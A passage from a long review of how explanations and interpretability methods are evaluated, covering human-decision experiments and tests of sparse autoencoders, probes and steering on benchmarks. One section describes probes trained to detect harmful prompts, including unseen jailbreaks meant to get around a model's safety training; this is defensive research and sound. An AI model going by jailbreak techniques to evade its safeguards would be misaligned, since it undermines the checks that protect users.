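All three methods did slightly worse than the score alone, but the data are compatible with TreeSHAP reducing regret by 2.4 points, about a quarter of the loss. By the same calculation, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 4.4 points, almost half the loss, at the 10% significance level, though a merchant might be very happy with a much smaller improvement.

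Part of the problem is the realistic mix. With 15% fraud, a condition of 500 transactions contains only about 75 frauds, and these are the most expensive cases to get wrong. Adding more frauds would make the estimate more precise, but it would also make the mix unrealistic, which was the problem with the earlier study. Reviewing more transactions would keep the mix realistic, but detecting a reduction of two points would take about 2,400 per condition, or 40 hours of work at a minute each.

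Testing fewer conditions also makes smaller effects detectable. Dividing the same 3,500 transactions among three conditions instead of seven would have lowered the smallest detectable reduction from about 4.4 to 2.9 points. Researchers could use simulated users to choose the most promising explanation, then test it against the score alone and a placebo.

Running the conditions one after another is also a problem, because analysts may get faster with practice or slower with fatigue, and either change would look like an effect of the condition. The analysts worked first with the details, then with the score, and then with the explanations. Jesus and colleagues used the same order so that analysts could get used to each new piece of information before seeing another. Practice can't explain why the explanations slowed the analysts down, but fatigue might. Practice could explain some of the 28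 seconds they saved when they first saw the score.

A better design would rotate the order of the conditions to spread the effects of practice across them. With three analysts and three conditions, each analyst could start with a different condition and work through the others in blocks, repeating the rotation several times. Analysts might still remember from the explanation blocks which features the model relies on, so it would be sensible to start each block with a short warm-up that is excluded from the results.

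The three analysts were the merchant's whole fraud team, so the experiment directly tests whether these explanations help this team. It provides much weaker evidence about fraud analysts elsewhere, because 3,500 decisions by three people contain little information about how people differ. If one analyst ignores every explanation, a third of the data reflects that person's habit. Reporting results for each analyst would reveal such a difference, and repeating the experiment at other companies would show whether the finding applies more widely.

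The merchant still has little reason to add these three explanation methods to the screen, because explanations took up analysts' time and nothing in the data suggests that they reduced losses. To conclude that explanations make no practical difference, the researchers would have to state in advance the smallest reduction in losses worth having, then collect enough transactions for the whole confidence interval to fall below it.

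## What experiments on human decisions have found about explanations

The fraud study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations, and most single experiments have the same weakness. Meta-analyses reduce this problem by combining many experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks and scores, researchers first convert each result to a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of five points.

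### What explanations add to a prediction

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined results from nine articles on classification tasks. People who saw an AI's predictions with explanations did much better than people without any help. But in the eleven comparisons that also included a group shown only the predictions, with 999 participants in total, the explanations added almost nothing. Two of the eleven tested a certainty rating, which Schemmer and colleagues counted as an explanation.

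Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the analysis with 27 articles. This time the comparison with predictions alone included 7,706 participants, and the small benefit of explanations was statistically significant.

| Meta-analysis | Explained predictions against no help | Explained predictions against predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
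| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. With a standard deviation of ten points, Haag's 0.09 is a gain of about one percentage point. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it is unsurprising that individual studies disagree about whether it exists.

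Even this small estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, which covers problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, and its interval included zero. Haag was also fairly generous with the low-risk label, giving it to studies whose only fault was the lack of a published protocol.

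Haag included only tasks with right or wrong answers, and only explanations that were feature attributions, counterfactuals (the changes to an input that would alter the output) or similar examples. These averages are therefore weak evidence about the written explanations that language models produce.

An average can also hide differences between tasks. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly fall between −0.59 and 0.74 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is ten points, that range runs from a loss of about six points to a gain of about seven.

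### Comparing studies with and without explanations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared human-AI teams with people or AI working alone. On average, teams outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without.

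Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might want to pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. That advice goes further than their evidence, because they compared different experiments, and those with explanations may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. They suspected that the effect of explanations might depend on the type of AI, but didn't have enough studies to check.

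The same team later repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract 1,955 effects from them. Human-AI teams again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. But this time the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

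Luck is unlikely to explain the result, since a p-value of 0.002 would survive a correction for about 20 tests. But the studies again differ in other ways. Teams gained most when the AI was much better than people, which happened mainly in decision tasks. If researchers also tend to add explanations in decision tasks, explanations will appear to help even if they do nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result exploratory and say only controlled experiments can establish the cause.

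The automated method adds some uncertainty too. An AI agent from a different model family checked 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. It found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were equally small, and they caution that AI models from different families can make similar mistakes.

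### An experiment in which confidence ratings were enough

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested several types of explanation on the same tasks. Online crowdworkers judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, and answered LSAT logical reasoning questions. Some saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others saw explanations that covered the AI's preferred answer, its top two answers, or switched between these. The explanations came from LIME or human experts, depending on the condition.

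The percentages below come from Schemmer and colleagues, who collected them for their meta-analysis. The last row gives the range across the different explanations.

| Shown to participants | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 87.5 | 82.0 | 58.0 |
| Prediction with confidence | 90.5 | 89.0 | 69.5 |
| Prediction with an explanation | 91.0 to 92.0 | 87.5 to 89.5 | 68.0 to 70.0 |

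None of the eleven explanation conditions differed in accuracy from the confidence condition by more than 1.5 points, and the average difference was almost zero. AI help improved accuracy on all three tasks, by up to 12 points on the LSAT, but showing the AI's confidence as a number helped as much as showing an explanation. Explanations also made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so accuracy barely changed.

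The pooled estimate of 0.07 doesn't include this experiment because Schemmer and colleagues treated confidence ratings as explanations, which left no prediction-only group for comparison. A reader who regards a confidence rating as part of the prediction would count the experiment as further evidence that explanations add little.

The experiment used crowdworkers in place of real users, the reviews and questions had known answers, and mistakes affected nobody outside the experiment. Under the 2017 scheme, it is closer to a human-grounded study than an application-grounded one, although participants made decisions instead of predicting the model's output.

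### When the same explanation helps on one task and hurts on another

Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested explanations produced by Anchors on two real datasets. These explanations are rules naming the features that keep the model's prediction the same even if the others change. Participants predicted either whether a person's income exceeded a threshold or whether a defendant would reoffend.

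When people predicted incomes, their average accuracy was 64% without AI, 70% with the AI's prediction and 73% with the prediction and a rule explaining it. When they predicted reoffending, it was 63.7%, 63.9% and 60.0%. Each group had only 50 people, and Alufaisan and Marusich found no conclusive evidence that explanations had a meaningful effect. The best predictor of people's accuracy was the AI's accuracy. Participants had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change that ability.

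In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 people identified species in images. AI assistance made them more accurate and less uncertain, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the prediction alone. People copied the model's predictions, including wrong ones, more often when they saw explanations. They also did no better on their own after working with the AI, so the explanations do not appear to have taught them anything lasting.

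Explanations can change the kinds of mistakes people make without changing their overall accuracy much. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Carton and colleagues in which people judged whether online comments were toxic. Highlighting the suspicious passages left accuracy about the same, but people wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments and missed more toxic ones. They may have read only the highlighted words.

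### People who know the task use advice better

In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI teams did better than either partner alone when people were more accurate than the AI (an effect size of 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who kept the AI's accuracy and the interface the same across several tasks. Some participants also read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of case.

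| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, and a person who always knew which to believe would have matched those figures. The team came close on birds but did worse than the AI alone on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

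This matters for explanations because their main purpose in a decision is to help someone separate good advice from bad. Someone who knows birds can check an explanation that says a wing has a white bar, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little to check an explanation against. Explanations also had plenty of room to help with the hotel reviews, so a lack of room can't account for every disappointing result.

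### Experiments with professionals

Professionals have the knowledge to check an explanation. The clearest positive result with them comes from the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped more than its diagnosis alone, though by an uncertain margin. The fraud analysts gained nothing detectable from three feature attribution methods. The two studies differ in the form of explanation, the profession and the number of participants, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

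In another clinical experiment, Lee and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Vaccaro and colleagues, gave physical therapists an AI's analysis of each patient. The therapists corrected the AI by giving it feedback about particular features, and the AI used this feedback to produce the final assessment. This reached 93% accuracy, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. The published results compare this method only with therapists or the AI working alone, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the analysis and how much from the feedback.

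In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The pooled results therefore mostly cover only one possible use of explanations, helping people decide whether to accept or reject advice.

### Training explanations to improve decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write explanations that lead people to the right decision. Participants judged whether a short text came from a person or an AI. Half of the texts were Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other half from summaries of those posts.

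The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 unpaid volunteers. Three leading language models wrote the explanations, which listed features to look for but did not say whether a human or an AI had written the text. People were right 51.3% of the time. They classified 61.2% of the human texts as human, but also 58.8% of the AI texts, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

Shu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict people's decisions from a text and its explanation. It correctly predicted 71.0% of the decisions on new texts. They estimated that no predictor could exceed 72.9% without information about the person deciding, because people who saw the same text and explanation often disagreed.

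This network became a simulated user that scored new explanations. For each text, the language model Qwen 3.6 wrote eight explanations, and each received a reward of

max(1 + ln q, −5)

where q is the predicted probability that a reader would decide correctly. An explanation with q = 0.9 earned about 0.89, and one with q = 0.1 earned about −1.30, so misleading readers was especially costly. Training also penalised long explanations and large departures from the original model.

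In a randomised experiment, people who saw the resulting explanations were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. Shu and colleagues report an advantage of 8 to 12% over other training methods, including one that rewarded the model for its own accuracy and one that rewarded it for writing explanations an AI judge preferred. The results for these other methods are the fair comparison, because the 51.3% comes from the earlier data collection.

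The gain may not mean that people understood the texts better. Language models are good at this task on their own, and the reward rises whenever an explanation pushes readers towards the right answer, whether or not it helps them understand the text. A list of suspicious features, for example, can reveal the model's verdict without stating it. The experiment compared different ways of training explanations, so it doesn't show whether people would have done as well or better with the model's verdict alone.

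### How close the experiments come to real use

| Experiment | Participants | Cases | Result for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Existing reviews and test questions | No better than a confidence rating |
| Shu and colleagues | Unpaid volunteers | Reddit posts and AI rewrites | Better than explanations trained on other goals |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Published cases from an image quiz | 7.2 points better than a bare diagnosis |
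| Amarasinghe and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | Past transactions | No detectable gain over the score |

The last two experiments are application-grounded because the participants worked in the intended profession and did a version of their own job. All four experiments used cases with answers already on record, so mistakes could not harm a patient or customer. People may read explanations more carefully when mistakes have consequences, or less carefully when they have a queue of work. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that the tasks and participants researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

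### Do explanations add little, or did researchers test the wrong ones?

If current explanations add little to a model's prediction, their measured effect should stay near zero as studies become larger and more careful, and the type of explanation should matter little. The evidence fits both expectations. Haag found the smallest effect in the most careful studies and no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and examples. Bansal and colleagues also found similar accuracy with every explanation they tested.

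The other interpretation is that explanations help when they suit the decision and the person, and that most experiments have tested ones that don't. Haag connects this to cognitive fit theory, according to which people solve problems better when the form of the information matches the task. A list of influential features shows a fraud analyst what affected the score, but the analyst may need to know what the model did not take into account. On this view, effects should vary widely between tasks, and an explanation designed for a particular decision should work better than a generic one. The results of Alufaisan and Marusich fit the first prediction, although their groups were small, and those of Shu and colleagues support the second.

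Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) propose one such design in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They want language models to offer arguments and leave the decision to a person. A doctor, for example, would weigh the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. Their paper is an opinion piece with no experiment. They cite research in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong, so the proposal should be judged mainly on the cases the model gets wrong.

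Five of the 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained predictions in Haag's data had unusual results. Removing them left the average effect almost unchanged, at 0.10, but reduced the share of variation due to real differences between studies from 50% to 15%. Most of the experiments are therefore compatible with roughly the same tiny benefit. However, removing outliers always makes the remaining results look more alike, and if the benefit depends on the choice of explanation, the successes and failures would probably be among those outliers.

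The evidence suggests that attributions, counterfactuals and examples add little when shown next to a prediction in a classification task. A designer who adds one should expect a gain of about one point at most until a test shows otherwise. The few results on written explanations that a professional can check are more encouraging but much less certain.

Any failure can be blamed after the fact on a poorly suited explanation. To test whether fit matters, researchers would have to say in advance which explanation suits which decision. They could design one explanation for each of two tasks, then test both explanations and the prediction alone on both tasks. If explanations add little, all the groups with a given task will have similar accuracy. If fit matters, each explanation will beat the prediction alone on the task it was designed for and lose most of that advantage on the other. The gain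 should appear when the AI is wrong as well as when it is right.

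## Testing mechanistic interpretability on downstream tasks

Most experiments on human decisions test explanations of individual predictions. Mechanistic interpretability instead describes a network's internal computations, and few doctors or fraud analysts could use such descriptions directly. Researchers therefore often test its methods without human participants. They give each method a downstream task, which is a practical job such as detecting harmful requests, and check whether it outperforms simpler tools.

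### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations. A single number in the list rarely has one meaning, because the network spreads each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to untangle them. In the basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SAEBench*, the SAE takes the activations x of one token and computes

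h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from the features. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a penalty for using many features at once. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. An SAE may have a few thousand to a million features, of which 20 to 200 are typically active on any one token. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. After training, a language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

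A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of labelled examples. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and predicts that the concept is present if the sum is high enough. A simpler method, difference-in-means, averages the activations of texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't. The result is a direction in activation space, and a text's score is how far its activations point in that direction.

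Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. It usually replaces an activation x with x + αw, where w is the direction for a concept and α sets the strength. If w represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the model should start to mention the bridge. SAE features can be used for both probing and steering, because a probe can take the feature strengths in h as inputs, and each column of W_D is a steering direction.

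### How to run a downstream test

Testing a method on a downstream task starts with choosing the task. In a 2025 post on their search for practical uses of SAEs, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, that other people cared about, and that they could score objectively. They also wanted SAEs to have a plausible advantage on it. Otherwise, a failure would be weak evidence against the method.

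The evaluator then lists the simplest tools that could do the same job. For language models, these are usually prompting, fine-tuning and linear probes. Every tool gets the same labelled data and a comparable amount of tuning. Researchers skimp on this step more than any other, because they have spent months on their own method and far less time on the alternatives.

Each tool's settings have to be chosen on validation data and scored on separate test data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) add a rule they call the quiver of arrows. A practitioner has several methods and picks whichever scores best on the validation data. A new method's value is how much the practitioner's test score changes when that method is added to the options.

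That difference can be negative. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.91 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.89. The practitioner picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02 in test AUC. A researcher who instead tried dozens of SAEs and reported the best test score would overstate the method's performance, since one of them is likely to score well by chance.

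### Whether sparsity and reconstruction predict practical results

Developers of new SAE designs usually compare them on how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. One common reconstruction score, loss recovered, depends on how well the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's version of the activations replaces the original:

(H* − H₀) ÷ (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and H₀ is its error when those activations are set to zero. If these errors are 2, 2.4 and 10, the score is (2.4 − 10) ÷ (2 − 10), or 95%.

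Karvonen and colleagues explain how reconstruction and sparsity scores can mislead. An SAE with unlimited features could give every possible list of activations its own feature. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature per token and explain nothing. A more realistic failure is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can use one fewer active feature on pigs by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead of "pig" and "mammal". This improves sparsity, but an engineer who used the apparent mammal feature to find texts about mammals would miss texts about pigs.

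SAEBench scores more than 200 newly trained sparse autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. Some measures test individual concepts, while others are closer to practical tasks, such as removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology or removing gender bias from a profession classifier.

Reconstruction did not reliably predict the other results. On the main test model, Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, came fifth of seven on reconstruction at low L0 but was best on five of the eight measures over the usual range of L0. Increasing the SAE's size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and the scores for readable labels but worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. An engineer who relied on reconstruction would often have chosen the wrong design and been too confident in a larger SAE.

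Most of the eight measures are proxies for usefulness, and two of them did poorly in a later audit. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the suite, which he had helped build. He ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is probably real.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
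|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Readability of features, judged by a language model | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 features (SCR) | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one classifier and sparing others, 50 features (TPP) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

TPP's smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. With 500 features, TPP and SCR scores also got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends dropping both measures. Matryoshka's five wins include these two, so the evidence in its favour is weaker than it first appeared, although its advantage on absorption does not depend on them.

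His audit also limits what developers can claim about small improvements. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the measures ranked them in roughly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. When he compared four versions of Matryoshka that differed in one setting, the correlation was 0.08. On several measures, a different version scored best in each of three training runs.

Probing experiments independently support the original finding that reconstruction is a poor guide. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing results that was not statistically significant. Their accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

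### Detecting concepts with probes

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet is happy. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and trained probes on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. As baselines, they trained logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the model's raw activations.

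With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the set of candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected this, because a probe with enough data hardly needs readable features. They had hoped that SAEs would help under harder conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

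The researchers also tested the probes on data unlike the training data. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best SAE feature for this had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on the same texts translated into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it worked only in English.

An earlier report by Bricken and colleagues found SAE probes slightly better than ordinary probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such a result. When their SAE probes used only the last token of each text, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the strongest response anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also draw on the whole text. These percentages are rough, because they match 1, 9 and 4 wins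 out of 46 datasets, while the paper mentions 60 for this test.

Smith and colleagues chose a more obviously useful task, detecting prompts in which a user wants something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training, and the jailbreaks in the test set were absent from the training set. They also altered some harmful-looking prompts to make them harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained.

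Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded information needed for the task.

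SAEs were useful for checking the data. Smith and colleagues learned from SAE features that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the comparison. This may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have relied on the formatting. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar difference in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where the AI-written ones more often ended in a full stop. They could also find this with logistic regression, by looking at the tokens it responded to most.

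One result did favour SAEs. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. The feature was not trained on the faulty labels, which probably kept it from learning their errors.

### What the probing results count against

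After these and similar results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to part of the reasoning in the post's comments. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better sparse probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classifiers, not about SAEs. He also doesn't count a linear probe as an interpretability tool when nobody examines the direction it has learned. The probe's success would then suggest that interpretability as a whole, not only SAEs, is less necessary for this task.

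One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a method that does much worse than a linear probe has failed to find something important, though a narrow loss would have been acceptable. The researcher added that the probing experiment was only one reason for the change of priorities, along with several failed applications and known faults such as absorption.

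Another commenter suggested that the model might have a concept close to harmful intent but not identical to the benchmark's. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would then do worse on the benchmark than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though the SAE would better predict what the model will do. The commenter proposed predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. This is a good objection, and it could be tested with the same prompts and probes.

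Marks would look for tasks where nobody has data that isolates the relevant concept. For example, in the training data for a profession classifier, every doctor might be a man and every nurse a woman. A probe trained on these data can't separate gender from profession, but a person reading SAE labels can switch off the features about gender. Marks and others showed that this works. A later result weakened the example, because deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought but still expects interpretability to help where no such shortcut exists. Someone in the same discussion questioned whether such cases would arise often, since people could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

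### Steering and detecting concepts on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features, which should have favored SAEs. For each concept, the training data had 72 texts containing it, written by a language model, and 72 texts from the unsteered model.

In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while including the concept in its answer. A language model gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignored the instruction, rated 2, 0 and 2, would therefore score 0,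 whereas the ordinary average would be 1.33.

The detection test measured how well each method could distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. Some texts without the concept were deliberately confusing because they used a related word in another sense.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
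| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns both jobs together | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

For steering, prompting means telling the model to include the concept, using a prompt written by another language model. Prompting did far better than the SAEs, and the gap grew with model size. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs scored about 0.16 on both. Much larger models have appeared since, and these results give no reason to expect SAEs to catch up on them.

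Linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, so a direction that reveals a concept isn't necessarily one the model uses to produce it. The detection results need some caution because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, and a task that word counts can nearly solve is a weak test of methods that look inside the model.

Wu and colleagues think poor labels are partly to blame for the SAEs' results. The detection scores support this, since choosing features with the training texts raised the SAEs' AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The same change did not improve steering, but Wu and colleagues chose the features by how well each one detected the concept, which might not be the right criterion for steering.

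In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up with a better way of selecting and labelling features. Their SAEs came close to LoRA on AxBench, a large improvement on the original result. As they acknowledge, this is a partial rebuttal. If their scores are comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, matching LoRA would still leave SAEs well behind prompting. Their method also uses labelled data, although the main attraction of SAEs is that they find concepts without it. They also report evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, which is another reason to doubt that sparsity scores predict usefulness.

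The four negative results are not all independent. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote the SAEBench and probing papers and the DeepMind post, while AxBench comes mainly from a group at Stanford. All four used open models with at most about nine billion parameters, and Karvonen and colleagues found that some of their results changed between a very small model and Gemma-2-2B.

### Testing whether a method finds the right parts

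A benchmark can also test whether a method describes the network correctly, without measuring whether it helps with a practical task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) does this with two tests. One measures how well methods find the circuit for a task, meaning the components and connections the model relies on to perform it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, explains that the score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A method scores well if small circuits already reproduce the model's behaviour.

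The other test concerns where the model stores a particular variable. Suppose a researcher claims that one feature holds the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. If so, changing the feature from "second" to "third" should make the model pick the third option. The benchmark makes changes like this and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

The best method for finding variables was distributed alignment search, which learns from examples in which the variable is already known. SAE features did no better than the raw activations. This comparison is relevant to Marks's objection because it tests whether SAEs isolate the model's variables, without relying on how well a sparse probe generalises. It isn't decisive either, because training on known variables gives distributed alignment search an advantage over SAEs. In the later competition, entrants improved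 on the earlier results for variables by using non-linear methods. That could mean the model doesn't always store a variable along a straight line, which is the only form an ordinary SAE can represent.

A high score on MIB is evidence that a circuit is faithful to the model, but it does not show that the circuit would help anyone repair the model or predict its failures. Similarly, a detector can identify harmful requests well without describing the model correctly.

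### Where downstream tests belong among the levels

Some researchers call downstream tests application-grounded because the tasks are real. Under the definitions that Doshi-Velez and Kim gave in 2017, however, these tests are functionally grounded because no person takes part. The confusion arises because the three levels depend on both who takes part and how realistic the task is. In the original scheme, the task becomes more realistic as the participants come closer to the intended users, but in practice some evaluations combine the two differently.

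| Who takes part | Formula or simplified task | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Counting active features | Detecting harmful requests |
| Lay people | Choosing medicines for aliens | Judging food, if they are the app's users |
| Domain experts | Doctors predicting a model's output | Analysts reviewing transactions for fraud |

Downstream tests fall in the top right-hand cell, which has no name of its own in the scheme. They differ in how realistic their tasks are. AxBench uses texts that a language model wrote for the benchmark. The harmful-request test uses collected prompts with known jailbreaks, which is more realistic, but less so than monitoring live traffic from users who invent new jailbreaks.

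Whether an evaluation needs human participants depends on the claim it tests. If a company wants an automatic filter for harmful requests, nobody will read an explanation, so a test without people can refute the claim that SAEs make a better filter. However, Doshi-Velez and Kim's account implies that explanation may not be needed in this case, and the linear probe performed best without explaining anything. If the claim is that SAE features help engineers understand a model, the same test provides very little evidence, and the evaluator has to study engineers. Reporting "no people, real task" is clearer than choosing one of the three names.

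In DeepMind's recent writing, the phrase "proxy task" has yet another meaning, a measurable task that stands in for a distant safety goal.

### Practical results against understanding

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., December 2025) makes the fullest case for judging the field by practical results. The DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving particular safety problems, measuring its progress on proxy tasks. The post recommends trying simple tools first, including prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's chain of thought, and designing new methods only when these fail.

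The argument for testing on downstream tasks is that nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so nobody can mark an SAE's features right or wrong. Researchers can easily spend years improving a score, as they did with reconstruction, without noticing that it brings no practical benefit. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. Many of those goals would need only an approximate understanding.

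The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent papers that make a related demand, sometimes under the name of actionable interpretability. They call for interpretability to produce reproducible, falsifiable claims and to be more useful for model evaluation and downstream applications. The survey treats pragmatic interpretability and the ambitious search for complete understanding as separate orientations, with different goals and trade-offs.

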